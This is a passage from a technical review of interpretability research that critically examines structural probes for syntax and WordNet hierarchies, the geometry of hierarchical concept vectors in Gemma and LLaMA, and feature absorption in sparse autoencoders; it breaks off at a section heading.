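The share of correct links rose from 79.8% to 83.7% for BERT-base and from 81.7% to 85.9% for layer 16 of BERT-large. The improvement was clearest for long sentences and for probes with few dimensions. The share fell from 26.8% to 25.8% for ELMo's plain word vectors and from 48.9% to 45.7% for a representation of word order alone. Chen and colleagues conclude that the new probe is more sensitive to syntax and not just a better parser.

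This is reasonable evidence, but Chen and colleagues left out the untrained layer, which was the strongest baseline in the original study. If the hyperbolic probe had also gained four points on that layer, the improvement would have come from the probe. A better fit to a tree also doesn't show that the representations are hyperbolic, because a hyperbolic probe is suited to fitting trees whatever the shape of its input. Chen and colleagues themselves say they cannot draw that conclusion.

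### Links between distant words

An average score can hide which links a probe recovers. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, trained structural probes on Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large, then tested them on natural sentences and 80,000 artificial ones. In sentences such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", putting three words between the subject and verb reduced accuracy on the link between them by about 40 percentage points. For links ten levels deep in natural sentences, the probe did no better than distances between the raw representations.

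The probes still found links far more accurately overall than either a chain of neighbouring words or the raw representations, so they recover some grammar. A word's predictability made little difference. But accuracy was highest for the links that a chain would also get right, and lowest for the deep ones that distinguish a hierarchy from a sequence. Anyone who claims that a model encodes "entire syntax trees", as Hewitt and Manning put it, should therefore also report scores for links between distant words.

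Researchers still use the method, mostly with the same rank. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) fits one 64-dimensional probe to each layer it examines. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) uses a probe of the same rank to test a different theory of grammar and reports effects of about 5–20% of the baseline distance. Word order could easily produce effects of that size, so the tests need to control for it.

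*H-Probes* (2026) looks for trees in the reasoning of two 14-billion-parameter models on school mathematics problems. Predicted and true distances correlated at only 0.29 and 0.26, although both correlations exceeded a shuffled baseline. Probes trained on five separate subsets of the examples found broadly similar directions. That makes chance an unlikely explanation, but a shortcut present in all five subsets would also produce similar directions.

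### Recovering distances in WordNet

Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, applied the structural probe to a taxonomy. They selected 35,352 noun senses from WordNet, favouring words with few other meanings, and counted the "is a kind of" links between each pair. They then trained a matrix with 200 output dimensions to predict these counts from a network's representations, and measured the correlation on words kept out of training.

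| Network | Trained on | Best correlation in any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec 2.0, 94 million parameters | Environmental sounds | 0.07 |
| Wav2Vec 2.0, 315 million | French speech | 0.13 |
| Wav2Vec 2.0, 315 million | English speech | 0.15 |
| Pythia, 70 million | English text | 0.12 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | English text | 0.29 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | Text | 0.42 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | Text | 0.42 |

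The speech models serve as a control, because one trained on French has little chance to learn what English nouns mean. It still reaches 0.13, slightly more than the smallest text model. Orhan and colleagues attribute this to sound. "Dog" and "hunting dog" are close in WordNet and also share a word, so a network can place them together by sound alone. Shuffling the words among positions in WordNet would not have revealed this. When the test words are new, their positions in a shuffled tree are unpredictable and the correlation falls to about zero, so any resemblance between related words, including in sound, is enough to give the real tree a higher correlation.

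The larger text models score far above the speech models, so shared sounds or spellings can't explain most of their results. Their scores also peak in the middle layers, which suggests that the networks do more than pass along the vectors for pieces of words. The layer-by-layer comparison includes only one network with random weights, a speech model. But Orhan and colleagues also found that Pythia's score rose over the course of training, which is good evidence that training, and not just the network's design, produced the information.

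Even so, a correlation of 0.42 leaves more than 80% of the variation in WordNet distances unexplained. Part of the shortfall may come from using those distances as the target. Orhan and colleagues acknowledge that a network need not encode the distance between "dog" and "river" as precisely as that between "dog" and "cat", and that counting links is a questionable way to measure distance. They also trained a probe to place directly linked words close together without matching other distances, and it recovered those links better than the distance probe did.

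### Held-out words and held-out branches

Orhan and colleagues held out about 20% of the words in each category for testing. The probe's training data therefore excluded test words such as "robin" but included most of the other birds. This shows that the result extends to new words in familiar branches, but not whether it extends to new branches.

The difference matters because a linear map can arrange flat groups into a tree. Suppose a network represents birds, fish, tools and vehicles along four perpendicular directions, with every group equally far from the others, so there is no hierarchy above the four groups. A matrix can send four perpendicular directions to any four points, so training can place birds near fish and tools near vehicles, as the supplied tree requires. The probe will then place a robin it has never seen among the birds, near the fish, and score very well on the test.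 If the analyst had supplied a false tree that paired birds with tools, the probe would have learned it equally well.

Parse trees are less open to this problem because each sentence has a different tree, so the probe can't learn one arrangement and reuse it. WordNet is a single tree, the same in training and testing, and the matrix for the larger Llama model has about a million adjustable numbers (200 × 5,120) to fit it with.

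Two controls would detect a tree that came from training the probe rather than from the network. The analyst could leave a whole branch, such as all reptiles, out of training and check whether the trained map still puts reptiles closer to birds and fish than to tools. In the flat example, training would give the map no information about where reptiles belong. The analyst could also keep the members of each small category together but swap the categories' positions in the tree, then train a new probe. If the false tree scores as well as the real one on held-out words, the network has the small categories, but the levels above them came from the analyst.

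Orhan and colleagues' results include neither control, but an earlier experiment suggests that the choice of held-out words can decide the outcome. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) describes the experiment, in which a probe with one hidden layer judged whether one word was a broader term for another. On a test of 576 pairs, its accuracy was above 90% when only the broader word was new to it, but below 60%, close to chance, when both words were new. The probe had evidently learned more about particular words than about the relation between them. This result may not carry over to linear probes, which are less flexible.

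### A tree that is recoverable but not dominant

A successful probe with good controls shows that the tree is recoverable from the representation by that kind of probe. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* also concedes that probes do not directly show whether a model has learned something, only whether the probe can extract it. A successful probe does not establish whether later layers use the information, or whether concept vectors estimated from WordNet have the geometry that a hierarchy predicts.

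Recovering a tree also does not show that the representation is organised by it. Orhan and colleagues plotted Llama's vectors for nouns in two dimensions before and after applying the probe. The nouns first formed many small clusters with only a rough division into broad categories, and the clusters followed WordNet only after the probe was applied. A dendrogram of the original vectors could therefore look quite unlike WordNet even though the probe succeeds, because the distances between those vectors also depend on everything else the network encodes about each word.

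An analyst can measure how prominent the tree is by calculating how much of the variation among words lies in the directions that *B* uses. On average, 200 randomly chosen directions out of 5,120 would hold about 4% of the variation. If the probe's directions held 60%, the tree would be a large part of how the network arranges its nouns. If they held 2%, the tree would still be recoverable, but the network would arrange its nouns mainly by something else.

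## Testing concept hierarchies found in linear directions

A structural probe learns its map from a tree, so its success may partly reflect that tree. An analyst can instead estimate a vector for each WordNet category from a list of its words and measure the angles between the vectors, without fitting the angles to a tree. But the word lists still come from WordNet's hierarchy. Every word on the "mammal" list is also on the "animal" list, and this overlap alone can produce some of the expected geometry.

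In the main study of this kind, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) derived the angles that a hierarchy should produce. They then looked for those angles in the language models Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3-8B.

### Token vectors and whitening

The last step of a language model combines a vector *λ*, which represents the text so far, with *γ*(*y*), the unembedding vector of a possible next token *y*. The probability of *y* is proportional to exp(*λ* · *γ*(*y*)), where the dot means multiplying the vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding the results. Gemma-2B has about 256,000 tokens, each with an unembedding vector of 2,048 numbers. These vectors are fixed, so "dog" has the same one in every text. The study therefore concerns how the model arranges its possible outputs, not how it represents a particular sentence about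 dogs.

The model's probabilities don't determine the angles between token vectors. Suppose two tokens have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular. Doubling the first coordinate of every token vector and halving the first coordinate of every text vector leaves the dot products between text and token vectors unchanged, so the model's predictions stay the same. But the two token vectors are now (2, 1) and (2, −1), with a cosine of 0.6. Any claim about right angles therefore depends on a choice of coordinates.

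Park and colleagues choose coordinates in which concepts that can vary freely of each other, such as the language of a word and the sex of the person it refers to, are perpendicular. They call the resulting measure of angles a causal inner product, and estimate it by whitening the token vectors:

*g*(*y*) = Cov(*γ*)^(−1/2) (*γ*(*y*) − mean of *γ*).

Whitening subtracts the average token vector, then stretches and squeezes the space until the tokens have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A typical whitened token in Gemma has a length of about √2,048, or 45, and the cosine between two randomly chosen tokens is typically about 0.022, the same as for random vectors, regardless of what the model has learned. When Park and colleagues subtracted the average without stretching or squeezing the space, the right angles disappeared.

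### Why a hierarchy predicts right angles

Park and colleagues define hierarchy using word lists. One category is subordinate to another if all its tokens also belong to the other. A contrast can also be subordinate to a category. The contrast between "dog" and "cat" is subordinate to "mammal" because both are mammals.

They then set a strict requirement for a concept vector. Adding the "animal" vector to the text vector should make animal words more likely without changing the relative odds of mammals and birds, or of any other kinds of animal. If it also favoured mammals over birds, it would be a mixture of "animal" and "mammal". Every animal token must therefore have the same product with the "animal" vector, so in this idealised picture "cat" is exactly as much an animal as "dog". With a suitable choice of origin, tokens outside the category have a product of zero.

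This condition fixes the vector's direction but not its length. Park and colleagues choose the length so that the projection of each member onto the vector ends exactly at the vector's tip. With lengths as well as directions, they can subtract one concept vector from another, and they prove that four relations hold whenever all the vectors exist:

| Perpendicular vectors | Example |
|---|---|
| A parent, and the child minus the parent | animal; mammal − animal |
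| A parent, and the difference between two of its children | animal; bird − mammal |
| A contrast between two parents, and a contrast between two children of one of them | animal − plant; bird − mammal |
| Two successive steps down the tree | mammal − animal; dog − mammal |

For example, let "animal" be (1, 0, 0), "mammal" (1, 1, 0) and "bird" (1, 0, 1). Subtracting "animal" from "mammal" leaves (0, 1, 0), which is perpendicular to "animal". Each child's vector is its parent's vector plus a component specific to the child.

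The theorem derives the right angles from a definition of concept vectors, but a trained model may have no vectors that satisfy the definition. Park and colleagues expect an exact match to be unlikely in practice, so the experiments test whether estimated vectors come close.

### Estimating 957 categories

They took categories from WordNet and listed all the words below each one, adding plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms. They kept only the categories with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, which left 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories. If a category had several parents, they used only one, and if a parent had only one child, they merged the two.

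Park and colleagues estimate a category's vector with a variant of linear discriminant analysis. They average the category's whitened token vectors and multiply the result by the inverse of the category's covariance matrix, which reduces the weight of directions in which the members differ. Without this step, the average would lean towards the largest subgroup. If 80% of the animal words were mammals, for example, it would be partly a "mammal" vector. They then set the vector's length to the average's projection onto the new direction. Because a category may have only 50 words in 2,048 dimensions, they stabilise the covariance estimate with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, a standard correction.

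A word's score on a category's vector is the inner product of the word's token vector with the category's vector, divided by the squared length of the category's vector. The words used to estimate the category's vector have an average score of exactly 1 by construction, so testing whether the category has a vector of its own requires words left out of the estimate. Park and colleagues estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words and scored the other 30%. The held-out words scored near 1 and random words near 0. When they shuffled the token vectors among the tokens, the held-out words scored near 0 too. They report similar results for verbs, and for nouns in LLaMA-3-8B.

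This is good evidence that words in a WordNet category share something beyond being on the same list. The result may overstate how much they share, because "dogs" can be in the held-out set while "dog" and "Dog" are in the training set, and Park and colleagues don't describe a step that keeps a word's forms together. Suppose a made-up category contains four forms of each word, with a cosine of 0.5 between any two forms and no similarity between different words. If the analyst estimates the category's vector by averaging, held-out tokens will score about 0.51 on average, halfway to a perfect result. Shuffling individual tokens doesn't reveal this problem, because it separates "dog" from "dogs". A better null model would move whole words, with all their forms, to new places in WordNet.

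### Right angles without a hierarchy

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, object that the same geometry appears where there is no hierarchy. They found similar right angles when they applied the procedure to nonsense categories (one contained "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine"), to lists of emotions, and to the animal categories with an untrained unembedding table. In their abstract, they call the original results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

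The nonsense categories are the most informative of these tests. An untrained unembedding table contains random vectors and receives no input, so it is much the same control as shuffling the trained tokens. The emotions are not a good null model because joy and sadness are kinds of emotion, so finding the predicted angles between "emotion" and "joy" would support the theory.

Golechha and colleagues included emotions because they expected opposites such as joy and sadness to point in opposite directions. In one version of *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, they object that individual "joy" tokens cluster around zero on the "sadness" axis, when they should have negative values. But Park and colleagues' definition predicts zero for every word outside a category, so "bliss" and "table" should both be at zero on the "sadness" axis. The observation therefore doesn't contradict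 the definition, though the definition may be inconvenient for steering, because subtracting the "sadness" vector wouldn't produce joy.

In an online reply, Park also pointed out that a plot meant to show a right angle between "sadness" and "sadness minus joy" contained no estimate of the "joy" vector. Using the critics' word lists, he found that the cosine for that pair was 0.68, which is far from a right angle. The cosine between "sadness" and "joy" was 0.22, a modest positive similarity that would be expected if both contain a component for emotion.

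### Six perpendicular tokens

The objection about nonsense categories is much stronger. Golechha and colleagues illustrate it with a vocabulary of six tokens, *a* to *f*, in a six-dimensional space. When there are at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening makes the token vectors essentially perpendicular to one another, whatever they were before. An invented category, "blegg", could then contain *a*, *b* and *c*, and a subcategory, "lant", could contain only *a*.

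Give each token a length of 1 and represent each category by its average. The parent is then *p* = (*a* + *b* + *c*)/3 and the child is *a*. Since the tokens are perpendicular, *a* · *p* = 1/3 and *p* · *p* = 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3. The difference is

*p* · (*a* − *p*) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0.

The parent vector is exactly perpendicular to the child vector minus the parent vector, even though "blegg" and "lant" mean nothing. This holds for any nested lists of tokens whose vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. If the parent list has *n* tokens, the average of their vectors has a squared length of 1/*n*. Its dot product with the average of any subset is also 1/*n*, so its dot product with the difference between the two averages is zero.

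In the blog post that sets out the example, Golechha and colleagues represent "blegg" by the sum *a* + *b* + *c*. The relation then fails, because (*a* + *b* + *c*) · (*a* − (*a* + *b* + *c*)) is 1 − 3 = −2, which corresponds to a cosine of −0.82. This slip in the example doesn't rescue the original result. Park and colleagues' rule for setting a vector's length turns the sum into the average, so their definition makes the two vectors perpendicular. The example's other two relations, which involve differences between children, also hold for the sums.

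Whitening can't make all of Gemma's tokens perpendicular, because Gemma has 125 times as many tokens as dimensions. But typical cosines between tokens are 0.022, so the relation should still hold approximately for most made-up nestings.

Golechha and colleagues extend the objection to the shapes that Park and colleagues call polytopes. The vectors for "mammal", "bird" and "fish" form a triangle, and adding "reptile" gives a tetrahedron. But any three points form a triangle unless they lie on a line, and any four form a tetrahedron unless they lie in a plane, so almost any small set of categories in a space of 2,048 dimensions will form such a shape. Park replied that the theory also predicts that the tokens of each category should gather at its corner, and that in practice they are slightly dispersed around it.

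Even this stronger prediction needs to be tested on held-out words. If the token vectors are perpendicular and each category is represented by the average of its tokens, every token used to compute a corner projects exactly onto that corner, even when the category is nonsense. Park and colleagues made their plots with all the words in each category, so the words could cluster at the corners partly because of how the corners were estimated.

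### Separating the word lists

The two sides were partly discussing different versions of the study. Golechha and colleagues first criticised a 2024 workshop paper, also called *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. Park agreed in his reply that its experiments lacked sufficient baselines, and said that a second version now had them. The version published at the ICLR conference in 2025 includes these controls. Golechha and colleagues make the same objection to the ICLR version on a poster about their critique, but they don't discuss its most relevant control.

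One of the new baselines replaces each category's parent with a randomly chosen category. The cosine is then far from 0, which Park and colleagues take as evidence that the right angles are not merely a product of high-dimensional space. They are correct that unrelated vectors would fail the test. If the child and parent vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between the parent vector and the difference vector (child minus parent) is −0.71. But this baseline doesn't address the six-token example, in which the child passes the test because its words are also in the parent's list.

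Shuffling the tokens does address that example. A shuffled "mammal" list might contain the vectors for "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and the shuffled "animal" list would contain those three and others. Park and colleagues found that the cosines stayed near 0 after shuffling so, as Golechha and colleagues had argued, right angles found with complete word lists are not evidence of a hierarchy in the model.

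Park and colleagues then broke the nesting. They estimated each category from its own random 70% of the words, so that some of the words used for "mammal" were missing from the sample for "animal". The results differed:

| Token vectors | Cosine with complete lists | Cosine with separate 70% samples |
|---|---|---|
| Real | near 0 | near 0 |
| Shuffled | near 0 | about −0.2 |

A cosine of −0.2 is about nine times the typical cosine between random vectors in this space, so the difference between the rows is not small. A calculation that Park and colleagues don't include shows why the shuffled vectors move by roughly this much. Suppose again that all tokens are perpendicular and have length 1, and that each category is represented by its average. Let the parent's sample have *N* words and the child's *M*.

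1. The parent's squared length is 1/*N*.
2. Each word in the child's sample has a 70% chance of being in the parent's sample, so the product of the two averages is about 0.7/*N* instead of 1/*N*.
3. The product of the parent with the child minus the parent is therefore 0.7/*N* − 1/*N* = −0.3/*N*.
4. The squared length of the child minus the parent is 1/*M* + 1/*N* − 2 × 0.7/*N* = 1/*M* − 0.4/*N*.

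Dividing the product by the two lengths gives a cosine of

−0.3/√(*N*/*M* − 0.4).

The expected cosine is −0.24 if the child has half as many words as the parent, −0.19 if it has a third as many, and −0.10 if it has a tenth. Meaningless categories should therefore give values close to those that Park and colleagues observed for shuffled vectors. The calculation also applies to two successive steps down the tree, where the expected cosine is −0.27 if each category has half as many words as the one above. Here too, Park and colleagues found clearly negative values for shuffled vectors and values near 0 for real ones.

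The cosine for real vectors stays near 0 because the members of a category share a component, which is present in every sample. Even a weak similarity is enough. If any two animal words have a cosine of 0.05, and the samples for "animal" and the child contain 700 and 350 words respectively, the expected cosine is −0.04, compared with −0.24 when the words share no component.

This control is evidence against the claim that random data reproduce all of the results. But it shares a weakness with the held-out test, because shuffling single tokens also separates different forms of the same word. In the made-up category with four similar forms of each word, the expected shift would be only about −0.13, so some of the gap between real and shuffled vectors could come from plural and capitalized forms.

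### A child made of random animals

The calculation for words with a cosine of 0.05 assumes only that the child's words are animals, so it applies equally whether the 350 words are mammals or animals the analyst picked at random. Finding the right angle, and finding it again in separate samples, would therefore be compatible with a model that has no group for mammals.

Each animal's vector is the sum of a part that all animals share and a part of its own. Averaging the vectors of a random half of the animals (the "child") keeps the shared part and mostly cancels the individual parts. The average over all animals (the "parent") contains the same shared part, so subtracting it from the child leaves a small remainder of individual differences, which is nearly perpendicular to the parent. A random list of animals would therefore pass the test about as well as "mammal" does.

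With simple averages, a real subgroup can even do worse than a random one. Suppose 80% of the animal words are mammals and the rest are birds. Suppose also that each word's vector is the sum of a shared "animal" component and either a "mammal" or a "bird" component, and that these three components are perpendicular and have length 1. The vector from the average animal to the average mammal then has a cosine of 0.33 with the average animal, while a random child would score about 0. The discriminant method that Park and colleagues use should reduce this error, because it gives less weight to the direction along which mammals and birds differ. But the example shows that a cosine near 0 doesn't measure how well the child forms a group.

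The right-angle test with separate samples is thus evidence about the parent concept, "animal". It shows that animal words share a component and that mammal words have it too. A two-level hierarchy also requires mammal words to share something that other animal words lack.

### Similar siblings

Comparing siblings, such as "mammal" and "bird", gives better evidence for a shared parent. Their word lists barely overlap, so nested lists can't explain a similarity between their vectors. The theory predicts a similarity because each vector includes the vector for "animal". In the small example with "mammal" at (1, 1, 0) and "bird" at (1, 0, 1), the cosine is 0.5 because half of each vector's squared length comes from "animal".

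Park and colleagues compared the cosine between the vectors for every pair of noun categories with the number of links between those categories in WordNet. Their heat maps show that categories close together in WordNet tend to have similar vectors. When they shuffled which word had which vector, parent and child categories still had similar vectors because they shared words, but the vectors of siblings were nearly perpendicular. The sibling similarity therefore depends on which word has which vector, and the objection about nested lists affects it less than any other part of the study.

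It would still be better to compare the cosine between siblings with the cosine between unrelated categories than with 0. Gemma's vocabulary includes many tokens that aren't English nouns, so all the noun categories may share a component because they contain English nouns. This component would raise the cosine between "mammal" and "vehicle" as well as the one between "mammal" and "bird", so the evidence for an "animal" level is the difference between the two. The heat maps appear to show such a difference, since similarity follows distance within the noun hierarchy. Correlating similarity with distance only across pairs of categories that have no words in common would measure it more precisely, particularly if the analyst compared the correlation with results from shuffling whole nouns.

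Similarity between the vectors for sibling concepts, such as mammals and birds, doesn't establish the lower level of the hierarchy either. Two random halves of the animals would also have similar vectors, because both would contain the shared "animal" component. To test whether mammals form a group within the animals, an analyst could estimate the "mammal" vector from some of the mammals, then score the remaining mammals and the other animals on it. If the lower level is real, the held-out mammals will score higher than birds and fish, whereas held-out members of a random group of animals would score no higher than other animals. Park and colleagues published a comparison with random words, which is an easier test to pass.

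A hierarchy may also not require the exact right angles the theory predicts. Nava and Wyart explain the geometry through how often words appear near one another. They conclude that it is real and robust but need not arise from exactly perpendicular concept directions. A cosine of 0.1 where the theorem predicts 0 therefore doesn't rule out a hierarchy.

### Steering the last layer

Park and colleagues also intervene on the text vector. They take a contrast between two parent categories, such as "animal" minus "plant", scale it to length 1 and add it to the vector. They then measure the change in the log odds between tokens from the two parents, and between tokens from two child categories under one of those parents. Each table entry is the mean over all token pairs, plus or minus one standard deviation.

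| Parent contrast added | Change between the parents | Child contrast | Change between the children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| Fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

A change of 5.13 multiplies the odds of an animal word over a plant word by about 170. The average change between mammals and reptiles is close to zero, as the theory predicts. But a standard deviation of 1.22 means that the odds of a particular mammal word over a particular reptile word typically rise or fall by a factor of about 3. Two unrelated words would vary by roughly as much. After whitening, tokens have a standard deviation of 1 along any direction, so the difference between two randomly chosen tokens has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41.

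Although this looks like an experiment on the model's behaviour, the result follows from the token vectors alone. The log odds between tokens *y*₁ and *y*₀ equal the product of the text vector with *g*(*y*₁) − *g*(*y*₀). Adding a vector *v* to the text vector changes them by

*v* · (*g*(*y*₁) − *g*(*y*₀)),

whatever the text is. Park and colleagues note this themselves. An analyst can fill in the whole table without giving the model a single sentence, and its entries restate the inner products from which the concept vectors came. They do confirm that the estimated vectors have roughly the properties the definition requires. But they add no independent evidence that the model uses the hierarchy in its computation.

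The table also lacks a shuffled baseline, and Park and colleagues estimated its vectors from the complete word lists, so the tokens they tested had helped define the directions. Made-up categories would produce a similar pattern under these conditions. Suppose an analyst draws two lists of 100 random tokens, whose vectors have lengths typical for Gemma after whitening, and represents each list by its average. Adding the contrast between the lists would change the log odds between their tokens by about √(2 × 2,048/100), or 6.4. If the analyst then split one list into two arbitrary "children", the log odds between the children's tokens would change by about 0 on average.

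Real categories would still differ from random lists on new words. A contrast between two random lists should have no average effect on tokens outside them, whereas the held-out scores suggest that "animal" minus "plant" would also favour animal words not used to estimate it. A table of changes for held-out words would show the size of this effect, provided that all forms of each word are on the same side of the split.

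The method has two further limits. It handles only concepts whose members are single tokens, so it can't place "Babe Ruth" under "baseball player", as Sakata and colleagues point out. Whitening the unembedding vectors also gives coordinates only for the final layer. Park and colleagues leave open how to measure angles in earlier layers. An edit there passes through the rest of the network before it affects the output, so its effect can't be calculated from a single inner product.

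## What sparse autoencoders do to hierarchical data

Park and colleagues took their categories from WordNet before looking for them in the model. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need predefined categories, because it learns its own features. But when concepts are nested, some inputs activate both a broad feature and a narrow one, and the SAE's training objective penalises this. An SAE can therefore turn nested concepts into a flat list.

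### The training objective

An SAE has an encoder, which calculates how active each feature is on a given input, and a dictionary, which holds one vector for each feature. In the version that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used in *Towards Monosemanticity*, the encoder turns a representation *x* into a list of activations *f*, and the dictionary vectors *d*ᵢ turn that list back into an approximation of *x*:

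*f* = ReLU(*W*(*x* − *b*) + *c*)

*x̂* = *b* + ∑ᵢ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training sets the values of *W*, *b*, *c* and the dictionary vectors. It does so by making the following sum as small as possible, on average over many inputs:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* ∑ᵢ *f*ᵢ.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, called an L1 penalty, increases with the total activity of the features, and *λ* sets its strength. An SAE usually has many more features than the representation has dimensions, so it can reconstruct the same vector in many ways, and the penalty favours those with little total activity. Every dictionary vector has a length of 1. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving all the activations and doubling the vectors. Another common design, the Top-K SAE, has no penalty and instead keeps only the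 *K* most active features for each input.

The objective has no term for categories, levels or parents, and it treats every input separately. *C²R* (2026) identifies this separate treatment as the root cause of both problems described below, because no term rewards a "dog" feature for being active on all dogs.

### Splitting and absorption as first observed

Bricken and colleagues first described feature splitting in 2023, in a one-layer language model. They trained SAEs of several sizes on the same 512 units. The smallest, with 512 features, had one feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. The SAE with 4,096 features had three. One was active mainly on letters within base64, another mainly on digits, and the third on strings that encode plain text. Together they covered about the same inputs as the smallest SAE's single base64 feature. The SAE with 16,384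 features had many more base64 features.

The "base64" feature, which could look like the top of a tree, exists only in the smallest dictionary. Bricken and colleagues linked features from different dictionaries when their activations were similar enough. These links don't form a tree, because they found that features "may both split and merge" from one dictionary size to the next. They suggested that a small dictionary summarises a larger set of true features.

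Feature absorption occurs within a single dictionary. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) first described it in *A is for Absorption*, using spelling, where the right answers are known. In an SAE for layer 3 of the language model Gemma-2-2B, one feature appeared to detect words that start with S. Its F1 score was 0.81, where 1 means no missed cases or false alarms. But it did not activate on "short", and a feature specific to that word activated instead.

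The network still represented the first letter of "short", since a linear probe trained on the same representations could identify it. The dictionary vector of the "short" feature had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main feature's cosine, but the "short" feature was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Removing its contribution affected the model's spelling of the word far more than removing any other feature's. Removing the feature no longer had a significant effect once Chanin and colleagues had taken the "starts with S" direction out of its vector.

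They found absorption in every SAE they tested on language models, including Top-K SAEs. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that in a broad comparison of dictionaries, the average absorption rate reached about 0.35 and rose with dictionary size and sparsity. The rate is the number of absorbed cases divided by the number of words the probe classifies correctly. It probably understates absorption, because it counts a case only if the main features don't activate at all and one other feature clearly dominates.

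### Why absorption lowers the penalty

Suppose a network represents "dog" and "labrador" by two perpendicular directions, each of length 1. Ignoring whatever is specific to poodles, a poodle's representation is just the "dog" vector, and a labrador's is the sum of both. An SAE with one feature for each direction reconstructs a labrador perfectly with two activations of 1, so the L1 penalty is 2.

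If the "labrador" vector in the dictionary is replaced with one that points along the sum, the new feature can reconstruct a labrador by itself. By Pythagoras's theorem, the sum has a length of √2, so the new feature needs an activation of 1.41, and the "dog" feature can be inactive on labradors. The reconstruction is still perfect. The sparsity penalty for a poodle is still 1, and the penalty for a labrador falls by about 30%.

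Training can reach this solution gradually, because every step towards it reduces the penalty. If the labrador feature takes over a share *δ* of the "dog" vector, the total activity on a labrador is

(1 − *δ*) + √(1 + *δ*²),

which falls steadily from 2 at *δ* = 0 to 1.62 at *δ* = 0.5 and 1.41 at *δ* = 1. Chanin and colleagues prove a similar result without fixing the length of the dictionary vectors. In their version the cost falls from 2 to 1, so the incentive is even stronger.

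The replacement works only because labradors are always dogs. If "red" and "triangle" occur independently, the dictionary still needs a vector for triangles that aren't red, and replacing "triangle" with a merged vector would make the reconstruction of those inputs worse. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a small simulation with four perpendicular features and an SAE with exactly four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature occurred only together with another, the SAE absorbed the broader feature into the narrower one and left the other two intact. The four directions were the same in both runs, so the nesting caused the failure.

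Absorption can be partial, so an analyst who checks only whether a feature is on or off may miss it. In one variation, the strength of the true broad feature varied from input to input. A single merged vector can't follow such changes, so the autoencoder's broad feature stayed slightly active as a correction. Its activation was 0.22 instead of 1 when both true features were at full strength, and it switched off when the true broad feature's strength fell to 0.75. In another variation, the narrow feature occurred without the broad one 5% of the time, and the activation of the autoencoder's broad feature on inputs with both fell only to 0.67.

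A Top-K SAE has no L1 penalty, but it allows at most K active features per input. Coding a labrador with one feature instead of two therefore leaves room for another feature, which can reduce the error elsewhere.

### Dorrell's condition for an optimal dictionary

The dog example compares two particular dictionaries. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives a condition that any optimal dictionary must meet, without assuming how the data arose. It uses the same reconstruction error and L1 penalty, but gives each input its best possible activations instead of requiring an encoder to compute them.

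The derivation depends on whether a small change to one feature's activations could reduce the loss. If a dictionary has separate "dog" and "labrador" features, slightly lowering the activation of "dog" whenever "labrador" is active, and tilting the "labrador" vector towards "dog" to compensate, reduces total activity. This is always possible because "dog" is active on every labrador, so its activation can be lowered. With "red" and "triangle", the same change would push "red" below zero on triangles that aren't red, and activations can't be negative. Raising all the activations of "red" to avoid this would add more activity than the change removes.

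For two features *i* and *j* that are sometimes both off, the condition is

1 − cos(*d*ᵢ, *d*ⱼ) ≤ max(*f*ⱼ) / mean(*f*ⱼ),

where the maximum covers only inputs on which feature *i* is off, and the mean covers all inputs. In words, when one feature is off, the other must still reach a high enough value compared with its average. The more their directions differ, the higher that value must be. The full condition covers all the features at once. For each feature *i*, the list of values 1 − cos(*d*ᵢ, *d*ⱼ) for every other feature *j* must be a weighted average of the lists of *f*ⱼ / mean(*f*ⱼ) on inputs where *i* is off.

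Let *i* be "dog" and *j* be "labrador". Whenever "dog" is off, "labrador" is off, so the right-hand side is 0. The condition then holds only if the cosine is 1, which would make the two vectors identical. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain a feature that is active only when another one is.

There are two ways to repair such a dictionary:

- Splitting drops "dog" and uses "labrador", "poodle" and other breeds instead.
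- Absorption keeps "labrador" and turns "dog" into "dog, but not a labrador".

Either way, no two features are active on the same dog. Dorrell describes absorption as splitting with a leftover category. If labradors make up 1% of the inputs and the absorbed "labrador" feature is equally active on all of them, it reaches 100 times its average while "dog" is off. The condition requires only 0.29 times its average, because the cosine between the two features' vectors is now 0.71.

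The merged "labrador" vector also has the form that Park and colleagues' theory gives a child's vector, which is its parent's vector plus a component of its own. Absorption can thus remove the hierarchy from the pattern of activity while leaving a trace of it in the vectors' directions. The trace may be faint, as with the cosine of 0.12 for "short". Chanin and colleagues suggest that researchers might use such traces to recover hierarchies, and others have designed SAEs that build a tree into training.

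### The test on GPT-2

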